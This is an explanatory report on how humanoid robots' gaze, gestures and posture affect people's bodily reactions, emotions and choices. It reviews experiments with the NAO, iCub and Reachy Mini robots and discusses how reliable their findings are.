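# How humanoid robots' gestures and gaze affect people's emotions and choices

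## What robots communicate without words, and how it could affect people

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots affect one another. Part of it concerns how people respond when a robot with a head and two arms turns towards them, nods, points, or moves closer than a stranger would. Their pulse may change, they may feel watched or welcomed, and they sometimes do what the robot suggests, although nearly all of them know it is a machine.

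A *social robot* is built to interact with people through speech, movement or other social signals. A *humanoid robot* has a roughly human body plan, usually with a head, a torso and arms, and sometimes legs. The two categories overlap, but a humanoid that moves boxes in a warehouse need not be social, and a furry robot seal that people hold and stroke is social without being humanoid.

A *nonverbal cue* is any signal other than words. Urakami and Seaborn (2022), in *Nonverbal cues in human-robot interaction*, define it more narrowly as any stimulus to which a person assigns meaning, whether or not the sender intended it. They prefer this to a definition based on the sender because it is doubtful that a robot intends anything. Under their definition, the whine of the motors in a robot's arm counts as a cue, since people hear it and interpret it. A robot that gestures more is usually also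 noisier, so an experiment that compares a gesturing robot with a still one usually compares noise levels as well as gestures. The wider definition is safer for this report because a person's palms may start to sweat before the person has assigned meaning to a signal.

### Four modes

Researchers often sort the bodily cues into four modes, with names from communication studies.

*Kinesics* covers gesture, posture, gaze and facial expression. One robot that played catch with people threw up its arms or shrugged at a near miss, and shook its head when the ball was out of range. Gestures serve different purposes. A thumbs-up stands in for a word, a hand tracing the outline of a vase illustrates what the speaker is describing, and a nod can tell the other person to go on talking. The meaning of gestures that stand in for words depends heavily on culture, so Urakami and Seaborn advise designers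 to avoid them in most cases.

*Proxemics* is the use of distance. People keep a zone of personal space around themselves, and someone who enters it uninvited can provoke anxiety or even aggression. Experimenters have tested this with robots by having one intrude on a person's space during a shared task and then assessing how comfortable the person was.

*Haptics* is touch. In one study people held hands with a robot, and it turned out to be important that the hand was warm.

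*Chronemics* is the use of time in communication, including pauses, pace and how long each speaker talks. *Invisible Strings* (Lewis, Collins and colleagues, 2026) summarises research which found that people respond sooner to a robot that gestures faster, and suggests that the quick movement creates a sense of urgency.

Robots usually combine several kinds of cue. When a robot hands someone a bottle of water, for example, a well-placed glance makes the handover quicker, so gaze and timing work together. Cues strengthen one another when they agree and confuse people when they conflict. Yet most experiments vary only one cue at a time, as Urakami and Seaborn complain. Isolating a cue is a good way to find a cause, but the effect of a glance may differ in size when it comes with a voice and a moving arm.

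### From a cue to a choice

An *emotion* is a fairly short reaction to something in particular, such as fright at a dog or delight at a present. It usually brings bodily changes, a feeling and an urge to act. A *mood* is weaker, lasts longer and need not be about anything; someone can feel low all afternoon without knowing why. Psychologists often place both on scales of *valence*, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the state feels, and *arousal*, which is how calm or excited the person is. Fear and delight are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. Boredom is unpleasant, like fear, but low in arousal.

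Some instruments measure only one of the scales. Sweat on the skin, for example, tracks arousal but doesn't show whether the arousal is pleasant. This is a serious limitation in studying gaze, because people can take a direct look as friendly or threatening depending on the context.

The same two scales can also describe the emotion a robot displays, which is easy to confuse with what a person feels. In work that Lewis and colleagues cite, the rate of a robot's simulated breathing changed how much pleasure and arousal people saw in the robot. This doesn't show whether people's own feelings changed.

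One can lay out the possible influence of a cue on a person as a chain:

1. **Cue.** The robot's head turns until its eyes point at the person.
2. **Bodily reaction.** The person's heart rate, sweating or facial muscles change.
3. **Felt emotion.** The person feels pleased, uneasy or watched, or the person's mood shifts.
4. **Choice.** The person does something they would otherwise not have done, such as taking the robot's advice.

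Each link needs its own evidence. Suppose a charity collector steps into a pedestrian's path and looks her in the eye, and her heart speeds up. A wrist monitor would record much the same change whether she felt guilty, flattered or annoyed. Even if she is annoyed, she may cross the road, give five pounds to get away, or give because her sister has the disease in question and she donates every year. We can't infer her emotion, her choice or her reason for it from her heart rate. Nor can we infer from a donation that the eye contact influenced her, since the annual donor would have given without it.

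Not every influence passes through all four steps. When researchers added pointing gestures to the spoken directions of a small humanoid called NAO, the directions worked better. The obvious explanation is that pointing carries information, so it changed what people did, possibly without making them feel anything. If a gesturing robot gets more people to pick the left-hand box, that alone is not evidence of *emotional* influence. Experimenters would also have to measure emotion and rule out that the gesture simply told people something useful. Whether it is wrong to set off this chain of steps on purpose is a separate question, which measuring pulses or purchases cannot settle.

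### What "involuntary" means

A reaction is *involuntary* if it starts without a decision and the person cannot simply choose not to have it. Blushing is the standard example. Discussions of robots tend to confuse this idea with two others, which leads to faulty arguments about manipulation.

An unconscious reaction is not necessarily involuntary. Someone who drums their fingers on a table may be unaware of it, yet stops the moment a colleague complains. Blushing is involuntary but usually conscious, since people tend to know, often painfully, that they are blushing and cannot stop.

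People may be unable to stop a reaction but still able to choose whether to act on it. The smell of a bakery can make a passer-by's mouth water, yet he can walk on without buying bread. The smell may still make a purchase more likely, but only counting purchases can show by how much. People can also control involuntary reactions indirectly, by looking away from the robot or by meeting it so often that the reaction fades.

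Some measurements fit the definition more easily than others. Hardly anyone can stop sweating at will. Smiles are harder to classify because people produce and suppress them all day long. An experimenter who wants to call a smile involuntary needs further evidence, for instance that it begins too early to be a decision, or that it persists when participants try to keep a straight face.

### Why people respond socially to machines

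All of this depends on people treating a robot's gaze differently from the movement of an ordinary machine. Researchers have two main explanations for why they do.

The older one began with computers that had no body. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford, retested findings about how people treat each other, with a machine in place of one of the people. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded that people treat computers and television as real people and real places. Participants were polite to computers and treated one with a female voice differently from one with a male voice. A large face on a screen could invade a person's space, and movement on a screen had the same physical effects as movement in the room. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) describe the best-known of these experiments, in which people gave a computer tutor better marks when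 they were in its presence than when they were not, as a student might be kinder about a teacher who is in the room. Reeves and Nass argue that people respond this way because the human brain has not evolved fast enough to take account of twentieth-century technology.

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, emphasise habit instead. People have practised politeness and reciprocity so often that a few social cues are enough to make them respond this way without considering what they are dealing with. Nass and Moon call this "mindless" behaviour. It extends beyond manners, as people also thought that a television set labelled as a specialist provided better content than a generalist set. Nass and Moon deny that anthropomorphism can explain such results, because their participants were experienced computer users who were courteous to a computer even though they did not believe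 it deserved courtesy.

The second explanation is anthropomorphism, which Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) define in *On seeing human* as the tendency to attribute humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to nonhuman agents. They propose that people anthropomorphise more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit the thing in front of them, when they want to deal with that thing effectively, and when they lack social connection. A humanoid robot's shape meets the first condition. Even eyes or a voice may be enough to make anthropomorphism more likely, according to *Are you looking at me*, Chicago Booth's account of Epley's research for general readers.

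How much the two explanations conflict depends on the definition of anthropomorphism. Nass and Moon rejected the idea that people sincerely believe a computer is like a person. Epley and colleagues require only a tendency to see it that way, which can come and go in a second. Under this looser definition, much of what Nass and Moon call mindlessness could be quick, shallow anthropomorphism.

If people respond to a robot out of habit, reminding them that it is only a machine should change little, because they already knew that. If they respond because they anthropomorphise it, responses should vary from person to person, and lonely people should respond more strongly than those with company. The robot's shape should also matter more. Robots with a more humanlike shape do tend to perform better in social interactions, but the shape also raises expectations, and people have a worse experience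 when the robot's behaviour falls short of them.

Neither explanation implies that the response is involuntary in the sense above. Politeness to a computer seems more like drumming one's fingers than blushing, because a person who noticed it could stop.

### The robots in the experiments

Three humanoid robots, NAO, Pepper and iCub, appear often in this research. NAO, made by the French company Aldebaran (for some years part of SoftBank Robotics), is about 58 centimetres tall and walks on two legs. Its face cannot move, and its eyes are fixed and ringed with coloured lights. It therefore turns its whole head to look at someone, and can show mood only through posture, gesture, light and sound. Pepper, from the same company, is about 1.2 metres tall and has a wheeled base, expressive arms and a tablet computer on its chest. iCub, a research robot from the Italian Institute of Technology, is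 roughly the size of a small child. Its eyeballs move separately from its head, which is useful in gaze studies because experimenters can make the eyes meet a participant's or look away while everything else stays still.

Many of the studies were *Wizard of Oz studies*, in which a hidden person operates a robot that seems autonomous, speaking through it or choosing its next movement from a menu. This let researchers test conversations that the software of the time could not hold. They could learn how people respond to a certain behaviour, but not whether a robot could produce it unaided. The method can also bias the results, because an operator who knows what the experiment is meant to show may unintentionally run the robot a little better in one condition than in the other. Hiding the operator can also affect how people behave, since their willingness to approach a robot depends partly on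 whether they think it is autonomous or remotely controlled.

Most humanoids on sale or in trials in late 2026 differ from research robots such as NAO. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites an estimate by the analysts Counterpoint Research that more than 38,000 humanoids had shipped that year by the end of September, with most of the latest growth coming from theme parks, shops and public venues. Others are meant for warehouses. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the logistics company GXO plans to bring in up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed. Start-ups have begun testing humanoids in homes, but the experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) expect wider adoption there to take years. These robots are often much bigger than a NAO. NEO,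 a household robot from the company 1X, has a soft cover, stands 1.68 metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, according to the manufacturer's figures in Mchunu (2026), *1X NEO Review (2026)*. Some humanoids have almost no face; the G1 from the Chinese company Unitree has a smooth visor. A tall robot with a blank front might well cause more unease and less warmth than a knee-high robot with round eyes, but this is a guess until someone compares them. Many of these robots also still depend on people. Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reports that NEO sells for $20,000 and is controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. Its buyers are therefore in a situation similar to a Wizard of Oz study, where a hidden person controls the robot, except that they can know about the operator.

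## How the body reacts to a robot's gaze

Jari Hietanen's group at Tampere University in Finland spent more than a decade recording how people's bodies react to eye contact with another person, and then tested their reactions to a robot. In the earlier work, people sweated slightly more when a live person looked straight at them than when that person looked away. The difference usually disappeared with a photograph or recorded video of the same face. The group concluded that people react this way only when they feel that another mind is looking at them. A humanoid robot is a difficult case for this theory because it is in the room and its eyes point at the person, yet hardly anyone would say it has a mind.

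### What each measure shows

A *skin conductance response* is a brief rise in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweat. The sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, controls the sweat glands. The Tampere researchers tape two electrodes to the fingers of the left hand and record the largest rise between about one and six seconds after the robot comes into view. The response shows arousal but not valence. It also shrinks with repetition, so showing the same face too often may leave no measurable response.

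*Facial electromyography* (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles, including contractions too slight to see. The *zygomaticus major* in the cheek pulls up the corner of the mouth in a smile, and the *corrugator supercilii* above the eye draws the brows together in a frown. Pleasant things tend to raise activity in the cheek and lower it in the brow, so facial EMG gives some indication of valence. Because the response can begin within 300 to 400 milliseconds, many psychologists treat it as largely automatic.

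Cheek muscle activity alone does not show that a person is happy. People also smile at strangers to show friendliness or to get through an awkward moment, and psychologists disagree about whether facial expressions in company express feelings or send signals. Hietanen, Kylliäinen and Peltola (2019), in *The effect of being watched on facial EMG and autonomic activity*, showed 44 people a live model with a smiling or a neutral face. The difference in cheek activity between the two faces was larger when participants believed that the model could see them. If this activity reflected only private pleasure, it should have depended less on being watched.

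The heart slows for a moment when something catches a person's attention, then returns to its earlier rate within a few seconds. Psychologists call this *heart rate deceleration* and use it as a sign of *orienting*, the turning of attention towards something outside oneself. The heart slows more when that thing is emotionally important. A slower pulse in these experiments is therefore a sign of attention rather than calm, and it differs from the racing heart that follows a fright.

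Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp. The response to a single glance is too small to distinguish from the noise, so researchers average dozens of trials to find the typical wave that follows an event. The *N170* is a negative wave at the back and sides of the head that peaks about 140 to 170 milliseconds after a face appears. It reflects an early stage of perception, when the brain registers the face's features. The *P300* is a positive wave at around 300 to 400 milliseconds that is larger when something emotionally or personally important draws a person's attention. Over the front of the head, it may partly reflect activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in thinking about other minds, but neither it nor the N170 measures liking or fear.

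### Three seconds with NAO

Kiilavuori, Sariola and colleagues (2021), in *Making eye contact with a robot*, recorded skin conductance, facial muscle activity and heart rate while people faced a NAO robot and, in a separate block of trials, another person. They knew of no earlier study that had taken these measurements during eye contact with a humanoid. They recruited 48 people, mostly students, and analysed data from 42, including 29 women.

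Each participant sat in front of a window that the experimenters could switch between opaque and transparent. Behind it was either the robot or a research assistant of the participant's own sex, who kept a neutral face. In each trial, the window turned transparent for three seconds, then stayed opaque for at least 15 seconds. The head faced the participant directly in ten trials and was turned 65 degrees to one side in another ten. Half the participants began with the robot and half with the person.

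The robot got a livelier introduction than the human did. NAO stood up, said its name, nodded, moved its hands and turned its head to follow the participant, while the human assistant was a stranger whom participants knew only by name. The experimenters also turned off the lights in NAO's eyes briefly every three seconds to imitate blinking. They told participants that the electrodes on their faces measured skin temperature, so that they wouldn't think about smiling.

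The table shows the average responses for three of the measures. The effect size *d* is the average difference between responses to direct and averted gaze, divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. A *d* of 0.40 means, very roughly, that two in three people responded more strongly to direct gaze.

| Measure | NAO: direct / averted | *d* | Person: direct / averted | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
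| Skin conductance response (microsiemens) | 0.308 / 0.227 | 0.40 | 0.477 / 0.245 | 0.56 |
| Cheek muscle activity (standardised change) | 0.774 / 0.269 | 0.65 | 0.938 / 0.082 | 1.02 |
| Self-rated arousal (scale of 1 to 9) | 2.31 / 2.27 | 0.03 | 2.79 / 2.29 | 0.34 |

The robot's direct gaze raised skin conductance by about a third compared with its averted gaze, while the person's direct gaze nearly doubled it. The difference in cheek muscle activity between direct and averted gaze was also larger for the person. The brow relaxed more under direct gaze, and the heart slowed more, by about 1.5 beats per minute compared with 1.0 under averted gaze for robot and person combined. Kiilavuori and colleagues found no reliable difference between the robot's and the person's effects on the brow or heart, although a sample of 42 could easily miss a modest one.

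Over the trials, people's sweat responses to the person's direct gaze started much higher than their responses to the robot's, then fell more steeply. Getting used to the robot faster therefore can't explain why people sweated less at it.

People's reports only partly matched their bodily responses. They found it more pleasant when NAO looked at them (6.55 on a nine-point scale) than when it looked away (5.42), which agrees with their facial muscle responses. But they did not report feeling more aroused, although their skin conductance had risen. Kiilavuori and colleagues suggest that being asked the question reminded participants that NAO was artificial and so dampened the feeling. A difference of 0.08 microsiemens may also be too small to feel. The arousal ratings were near the calm end of the scale in every condition.

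Participants also rated how humanlike, alive, likeable and intelligent NAO seemed, and none of these ratings predicted the size of any bodily response. People's reactions may therefore not have depended on what they thought of the robot, but the evidence is weak. A sample of this size would reveal only fairly strong correlations, and the questionnaire used for the ratings has been criticized.

A more serious problem is that NAO can look away only by turning its whole head, so participants saw a full face in one condition and something close to a profile in the other. They may have responded to the view of the face as much as to the gaze. Kiilavuori and colleagues point out that experiments in which human models moved only their eyes produced similar bodily responses. This eases the concern for human gaze, but not necessarily for robot gaze. They also suspect that people feel snubbed when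 another person's head is turned well away. If that applies to NAO as well, some of the apparent pleasure at eye contact could be displeasure at the robot turning away. The experiment had no condition in which the robot neither faced participants nor ignored them, so there is no neutral baseline for comparison.

### When people believe the robot cannot see them

Hietanen said in Tampere University's announcement of the results that people treat the robot "instinctively as if it could see us". If that is right, the reactions should weaken when people believe the robot cannot see them.

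The group had a method for testing this from a 2015 experiment with human models. The researchers slid a transparent sheet in front of the window and told participants it was one-way glass, through which they could see the model but the model could not see them. Although the face looked the same as before, direct gaze no longer produced larger skin conductance responses, a stronger slowing of the heart or a larger frontal P300.

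In 2022, Kiilavuori and colleagues repeated the experiment with the robot NAO, again varying whether participants believed they could be seen. *Psychophysiological responses to eye contact with a humanoid robot* (Linnunsalo, Küster and colleagues, 2023) reports that bodily responses to the robot were weaker when participants believed it could not see them. However, *Autonomic and facial electromyographic responses to watching eyes* (Chen, Helminen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2022 experiment the cheek muscle's response still differed between direct and averted gaze, whatever participants believed.

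Chen and colleagues then found the same split in their own experiment with 25 people and only human models. Direct gaze raised skin conductance and slowed the heart only when participants believed that the model was watching them. The cheek muscle responded more to direct gaze in every condition, even when the model was a recorded video. Eye-tracking glasses showed that participants looked at the face in much the same way throughout, so the difference was not due to participants looking away. Chen and colleagues interpret the facial response as a highly automatic sign of friendliness, learned from smiling back at faces so often that even a face on a screen triggers it.

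However, a NAO can see. It has software that detects faces, and it followed participants around the room during the introduction. The one-way glass removed participants' true belief that a machine with a camera could see them. To find out whether people react because they sense a mind, the experimenters had to keep the robot's view of participants the same and change what participants thought the robot was.

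### Autonomous or on a stand

In 2023, Linnunsalo and colleagues randomly assigned 68 people to meet one of two versions of the same NAO robot. For 33 of them, it stood up by itself, said hello, gestured and followed them with its gaze. The experimenters called it by name and used the Finnish pronoun for a person. The other 35 met a motionless robot attached to a metal rod, with its charging cable plugged in. The experimenters called it "the robot" and "it", and let participants turn its head with the keyboard arrow keys. When the window first cleared, the robot's head was pointing the wrong way, as if by accident, and the experimenter used the keyboard to turn it to the front while the participant watched.

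The introductions changed how much control people thought the robot had over its own actions. On a set of questions about this, scored from −28 to 28, the group that met the lively NAO averaged 1.4 and the group that met the mounted one averaged −10.7. Since the first group's average was close to neutral, the comparison is between people who were unsure whether the robot controlled its actions and people who were fairly certain it didn't.

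Several effects of direct gaze appeared in both groups, despite their different beliefs. The N170 was larger (10.4 microvolts against 9.6) and peaked about six milliseconds earlier. Cheek activity rose and brow activity fell. People also rated direct gaze as more pleasant, whichever robot they had met.

The frontal P300 was larger for direct gaze among people who had met the lively robot (*d* = 0.42), but not among those who had turned its head themselves. Linnunsalo and colleagues interpret the P300 as reflecting a later stage of processing, when people try to work out what another agent wants from them, which requires first regarding it as an agent. They cite a similar pattern in an experiment with virtual characters, where beliefs about who controlled the character did not affect the N170 but did affect brain responses after about 200 milliseconds.

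Direct gaze did not raise skin conductance in either group, so that measure was inconclusive. Direct gaze did make the heart's slowing last longer, but only among people who had met the remote-controlled robot, the reverse of what the researchers predicted. The 2021 findings on arousal and the heart therefore did not replicate in a larger sample tested in the same laboratory with the same kind of robot.

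Linnunsalo and colleagues suspect that the 2023 results differed because the robot's eyelights didn't blink. They had switched off the blinking because it might have made the robot seem too alive to the group that was supposed to regard it as a machine, but the unblinking stare may have made it seem less alive to the other group as well. That could be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and habituation is at least as plausible. Participants in 2023 saw the robot 24 times for three seconds and another 160 times for half a second, and the longer trials could be six seconds apart, compared with fifteen in 2021. Skin conductance responses had already shrunk over the 20 trials per partner in 2021. A fairly inexpensive experiment that varied only the blinking would settle the question.

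The comparison itself also has a flaw. Participants who met the mounted robot knew that an experimenter was steering it, so they may have felt that a person was looking at them through it. Linnunsalo and colleagues reply that these participants firmly denied that the robot had a mind, but the questions were about NAO, not the experimenter. If a household robot has a human operator, its owner would be right to feel that a person is looking at them through it.

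Habit and anthropomorphism may each explain a different part of people's social response to a robot's gaze. The facial muscle reactions fit habit, since they occurred in response to direct gaze whether or not people regarded the robot as an agent. The P300 fits anthropomorphism better, since it did not grow with direct gaze among people who had met the robot on its stand. An older brain-imaging experiment, which Kiilavuori and colleagues describe, suggests that anthropomorphism has limits. People played rock-paper-scissors against opponents they believed to be a human, a humanoid with artificial intelligence and a computer making random moves. Brain areas that are active when people think about other minds responded only to the human.

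The N170 is the best candidate for an involuntary response, since it peaks around 160 milliseconds after the face appears, before anyone could decide how to react. But it is also the measure that the turned head affects most directly, because a robot's face may be easier to recognise as a face from the front. The smile is harder to judge. It can begin early, but in both the 2021 and the 2023 experiments the gap between direct and averted gaze kept widening during the three seconds, which is long enough to notice a smile and stop it. The experiments showed that people smile slightly at a robot that looks at them even when they think it has no mind, but the experimenters never asked anyone to keep a straight face, so it is still unknown whether people could have stopped themselves.

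The robot's design may affect the reaction as much as any introduction. Tampere University reports that people in its joint study with the University of Bremen attributed more of a mind to humanoid robots with eyes than to robots without them.

### Watching a robot look at someone else

In the newest Tampere experiments, participants watched an interaction instead of taking part in it. In *Spectator to a Meeting of Minds*, Linnunsalo and Hietanen (2026) asked 110 people to watch two research assistants sit face to face and either make eye contact or not. Another 113 people watched an assistant do the same with a NAO robot, which blinked, unlike in the earlier experiments.

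Seeing two humans make eye contact raised onlookers' skin conductance slightly (*d* between 0.23 and 0.29, depending on the comparison) but didn't affect their facial muscle activity. Seeing a human and a robot make eye contact increased activity in the onlookers' cheek muscles and reduced it in their brow muscles. Linnunsalo and Hietanen call this "somewhat surprising" and discuss it in terms of the minds that people attribute to each party. The onlookers may simply have been amused to see a research assistant stare seriously into the eyes of a very small robot, since facial EMG can't be used to distinguish amusement from friendliness.

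The human half of the study also helps explain the failed replication. After the first block, each participant in that half looked at one of the assistants alone, who either looked back or looked away. Direct gaze had the usual effect on skin conductance (*d* of 0.47) and on the cheek (0.53), but not on the heart. Linnunsalo and Hietanen think that participants had already seen that face too many times. If repetition can eliminate the heart's response to a live person, the missing response to a robot in 2023 is less puzzling and is weaker evidence about robots.

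Linnunsalo and Hietanen's group found that a robot's direct gaze moved the facial muscles each time they looked for this response in adults facing a NAO, in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Skin conductance rose in 2021 but not in 2023. In their introduction, Linnunsalo and Hietanen cite the group's earlier robot studies together as evidence that direct gaze raises skin conductance, moves the facial muscles and slows the heart, which makes the results look more consistent than they were.

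Nearly all of this evidence comes from one laboratory, using one model of robot and volunteers living in Finland, most of them women. Ayaz, a biomedical engineer whose team more recently linked people's vigilance around a robot to the hormone oxytocin, notes that the team tested only young men and used a single robot design.

### Infants who have never heard of robots

Adults have seen robots in films and know that engineers build them to seem friendly. They may react to NAO's gaze because they have learned how people are supposed to react. Babies have not learned this, and Linnunsalo told PsyPost that they do not know what humanoid robots are for.

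Linnunsalo, Yrttiaho and colleagues (2024), in *Infants' psychophysiological responses to eye contact*, tested 114 infants aged six to eight months. Each saw a live person and a humanoid robot that faced them or faced away. To check whether infants react to the turning of any object, the researchers also showed them a vase turned one way or the other, a control that the adult studies lacked.

The slowing of the infants' hearts depended on where the person and the robot were looking but not on which way the vase was turned, and the same was true of their facial muscle responses. The infants also paid as much attention to the robot as to the human, and less to the vase. Unexpectedly, they oriented more strongly to averted gaze, whereas adults in the 2021 study had oriented more strongly to direct gaze. Babies may be more interested in what a face is looking at than in being looked at. The effect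 appeared with both the human and the robot.

The babies' skin conductance did not vary with gaze direction or differ between the human, the robot and the vase. Since a live human had no more effect than the vase, it is more likely that the measure or the situation could not pick up differences in arousal at this age than that robots do not affect babies' arousal.

The experiment suggests that a robot's gaze can affect people even if they have never seen films about robots and have no notion of what a robot is. It does not show that the reaction is inborn, because by six months a baby has spent many hours looking at faces, and NAO's two round eyes above a mouth resemble a face.

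Neuroscience News' *Children Read Intent in Human Eyes but Not in Robots* (2026) reports on research in which children inferred intentions from a human's eyes but not from a robot's. A child's body can respond to a gaze without the child believing that somebody is looking, much as the smile and the P300 diverged in adults.

### Playing Chicken against iCub

In all the Tampere experiments, people only sat and looked. Belkaid, Kompatsiari and colleagues at the Italian Institute of Technology had people make decisions as well. In *Mutual gaze with a robot affects human neural activity* (2021), they recorded the EEG of 40 people playing the game of Chicken against an iCub.

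In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each must either swerve or keep going. The best result for a player is to keep going while the other swerves, and the worst is for both to keep going and crash. The better move therefore depends on what the opponent is about to do, which each player has to guess. People habitually look at an opponent's eyes for clues, so the game is a good test of gaze.

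Between rounds, the players had to look up at iCub, which sometimes looked back and sometimes looked away (World Economic Forum, 2021). *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* describes one way to make iCub look back. Cameras in the robot's eyes feed a program that searches for the participant's eyes. The robot's eyes then take 200 milliseconds to turn, and its neck takes 400. If the program finds no eyes, the robot looks at a preset point where they should be, so the participant still has eye contact with it.

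Players took longer to decide when iCub had looked at them. According to Robohub, the team interpreted the EEG as a sign that players were suppressing the distraction of the robot's gaze, which was irrelevant to the task. Agnieszka Wykowska, who led the research, compared it to playing poker against a robot that stares at a player deciding on a move, where ignoring the stare takes effort and slows the player down.

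The delay is the firmer of the two findings because EEG patterns can be interpreted in more than one way. *Robot's Social Gaze Affects Conflict Resolution but not Conflict Adaptations* summarises another experiment with iCub, in which participants did an attention task after the robot had met their eyes or avoided them. Eye contact changed their alpha activity, a rhythm of roughly 8 to 12 cycles a second that tends to grow stronger when the brain is blocking something out. The researchers concluded that people suppressed irrelevant information less after eye contact. This could be consistent with the game of Chicken results if people try to shut out a robot's gaze only when it gets in their way, but that explanation would be more convincing if someone had predicted the pattern in advance.

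Taking longer to decide does not necessarily mean choosing differently. Wykowska told the World Economic Forum that the robot's gaze also affected "the strategies we deploy in the game". A strategy is a pattern over many rounds, such as a habit of swerving after a crash, so it can change without eye contact making anyone more likely to swerve on the next round. *Mutual gaze with a robot influences social decision-making* (Kompatsiari, Belkaid and colleagues, 2022), presented at a neuroscience conference, still described the effect of gaze on social decisions as understudied. The delay may matter more to robot designers than the strategy. IIT's *When humans play with a humanoid robot, they delay their decisions* warns that a robot with social signals could distract people in factories or air traffic control, where they need to concentrate.

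An experiment on honesty by Schellen and colleagues provides more direct evidence that a robot's gaze can change people's choices. Participants could help iCub by giving it correct information, or give it false information and perhaps win a reward. After each choice, the robot either met their eyes or looked away. Eye contact made participants less likely to deceive the robot on the next trial, but only if they had just deceived it. Guilt would explain this, but so would an inference that the robot had noticed the lie and that another might not work. In that case, the robot's gaze would have changed their choices without necessarily affecting their emotions.

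## How robot gestures and posture change people's moods

The gaze experiments recorded reactions that lasted a few seconds. Moods last longer, so to change one, a robot probably has to keep expressing emotion for minutes at a time, often while its arms are busy. Engineers have usually made robots show emotion with set poses, such as both hands in the air for happiness, hands on hips for anger or hands over the eyes for fear. People recognise these poses easily, but a robot can't hold them for hours or use them while carrying a box.

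### Putting a mood into a gesture

*Affective Body Language of Humanoid Robots* (Xu, 2015), a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology, presents a model in which a robot expresses mood through the movements its task already requires. The mood affects only how the robot makes those movements, not what it does.

The model represents a gesture as an ordered series of poses, and each pose as a set of joint angles. The task restricts some of the angles. In a wave, for instance, the palm must face forwards while the hand swings between two points at the same height. Many combinations of angles meet these restrictions, and the robot's mood determines which one it uses. Joints that the task doesn't need, often those in the neck, can depend on the mood alone. The mood is a single number for valence, from very unhappy to very happy.

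Pointing is a good example because its purpose is so simple. The arm moves from a bent starting pose to one in which the forearm lines up with the target. Xu drew up these two versions for NAO, partly from research on how people move:

| Feature | Positive mood | Negative mood |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude (how far the arm stretches) | Arm nearly straight | Elbow bent |
| Palm | Up | Down |
| Index finger | Straight | Bent |
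| Head | Raised, facing the person or the target | Lowered, turned away from both |
| Speed, out and back | Fast | Slow |
| Hold time | Long | Short |
| Repetition | Draws back halfway and points again | Points once |

The cheerful NAO points by quickly extending its arm and holding it there while it looks at the person or the target. The gloomy one points at the same target by extending its arm halfway, lowering it almost at once and looking elsewhere.

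Xu then gave 24 industrial design students a set of sliders and asked them to make NAO point and wave in five moods. Their settings mostly agreed with the table. On average, they stretched the pointing arm further and lifted the head higher for happier moods, and they raised the arm's speed from about 25% of the motors' maximum for a very unhappy robot to about 40% for a very happy one. But most left the palm facing down even when the robot was happy, and some said that an upturned palm looked weird. They also bent the finger less than Xu had, because a bent finger might seem to point at the wrong thing.

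About a quarter of the students made the unhappy robot point very fast because they imagined it as angry or impatient. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant but differ in arousal, so a scale that runs only from unhappy to happy can't distinguish them. When Xu later tested an angry version of the pointing gesture, people thought the robot's mood was positive, apparently mistaking anger for excitement.

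The effect of hold time, the pause at the end of a movement, depends on the gesture, so designers can't simply compile a dictionary of expressive movements. A long hold makes pointing look helpful or emphatic, but it makes a wave look sluggish. In the game Xu used to test mood contagion, the robot made one arm movement after another, so Xu used short holds to convey a cheerful mood.

### How well people read a robot's mood

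In *Survey of Emotions in Human–Robot Interactions*, Stock-Homburg (2021) reviewed 43 studies of how well people recognise the emotions that robots display. On average, people identified the emotion 59% of the time from a robot's face and 58% of the time from its body. From the body, they recognised sadness most often (73%) and disgust least often (31%). They recognised fear 39% of the time from the face and 57% from the body. Stock-Homburg found no significant difference between faces and bodies for any emotion, though some of these comparisons rest on very few results.

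People recognize emotions better on human faces than on robot faces. *Co-Creating with a Robot Facilitator* (De Rooij, van den Broek and colleagues, 2024) compares the survey's recognition rates for robot faces, which ranged from 39% to 71% depending on the emotion, with the 56% to 93% that another team reported for human faces. The comparison is rough because recognition rates depend heavily on how many answers people can choose from and how similar those answers are. Someone who guesses among six emotions, for example, will be right about one time in six.

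Age also seems to affect how well people recognise emotions in a robot's gestures. Consoli, Mattutino and colleagues (2025), in *How Age Influences the Interpretation of Emotional Body Language in Humanoid Robots*, showed NAO's gestures to 20 people aged 71 to 89 and compared their answers with earlier answers from 176 children and 20 university students. The students recognised 87% of the gestures, the older adults 72% and the children 69%. Compared with the students, the older adults had the most trouble recognising boredom, interest and surprise.

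These rates overstate what people can read from a robot's body alone, because participants chose from a list of emotions and NAO's eyes lit up in a matching colour, such as red for anger and blue for sadness. The age differences are also less certain than the statistics suggest, because Consoli and colleagues analysed the 13 answers from each participant as if 13 different people had given them. The choice of gesture could matter more than age, since the older adults recognised one of NAO's two gestures for love 90% of the time and the other only 40%.

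A robot with fewer moving parts gives people fewer cues to its emotions. Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot, can move its head, two antennae and rotating base, but has no facial expressions. Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban (2026), in *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots*, showed 100 people in the United States and Britain ten short clips of it, with sound. Viewers picked the exact emotion from a wheel of 20 in 30.5% of cases. They recognised anger in 82% of cases, love in 1% and disgust in none.

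Viewers chose an emotion with the right valence 66% of the time and one with the right arousal 68% of the time. Rogel and colleagues take this as a sign that a simple robot can convey the general character of an emotion even when people can't name it. That is encouraging for robots meant to express moods, which often have no exact name. But guessing would get the valence right about half the time, compared with one time in 20 for the exact emotion, so the 66% is less impressive than it looks. Some displays were also misleading. For example, three quarters of viewers thought the one for love showed an unpleasant emotion.

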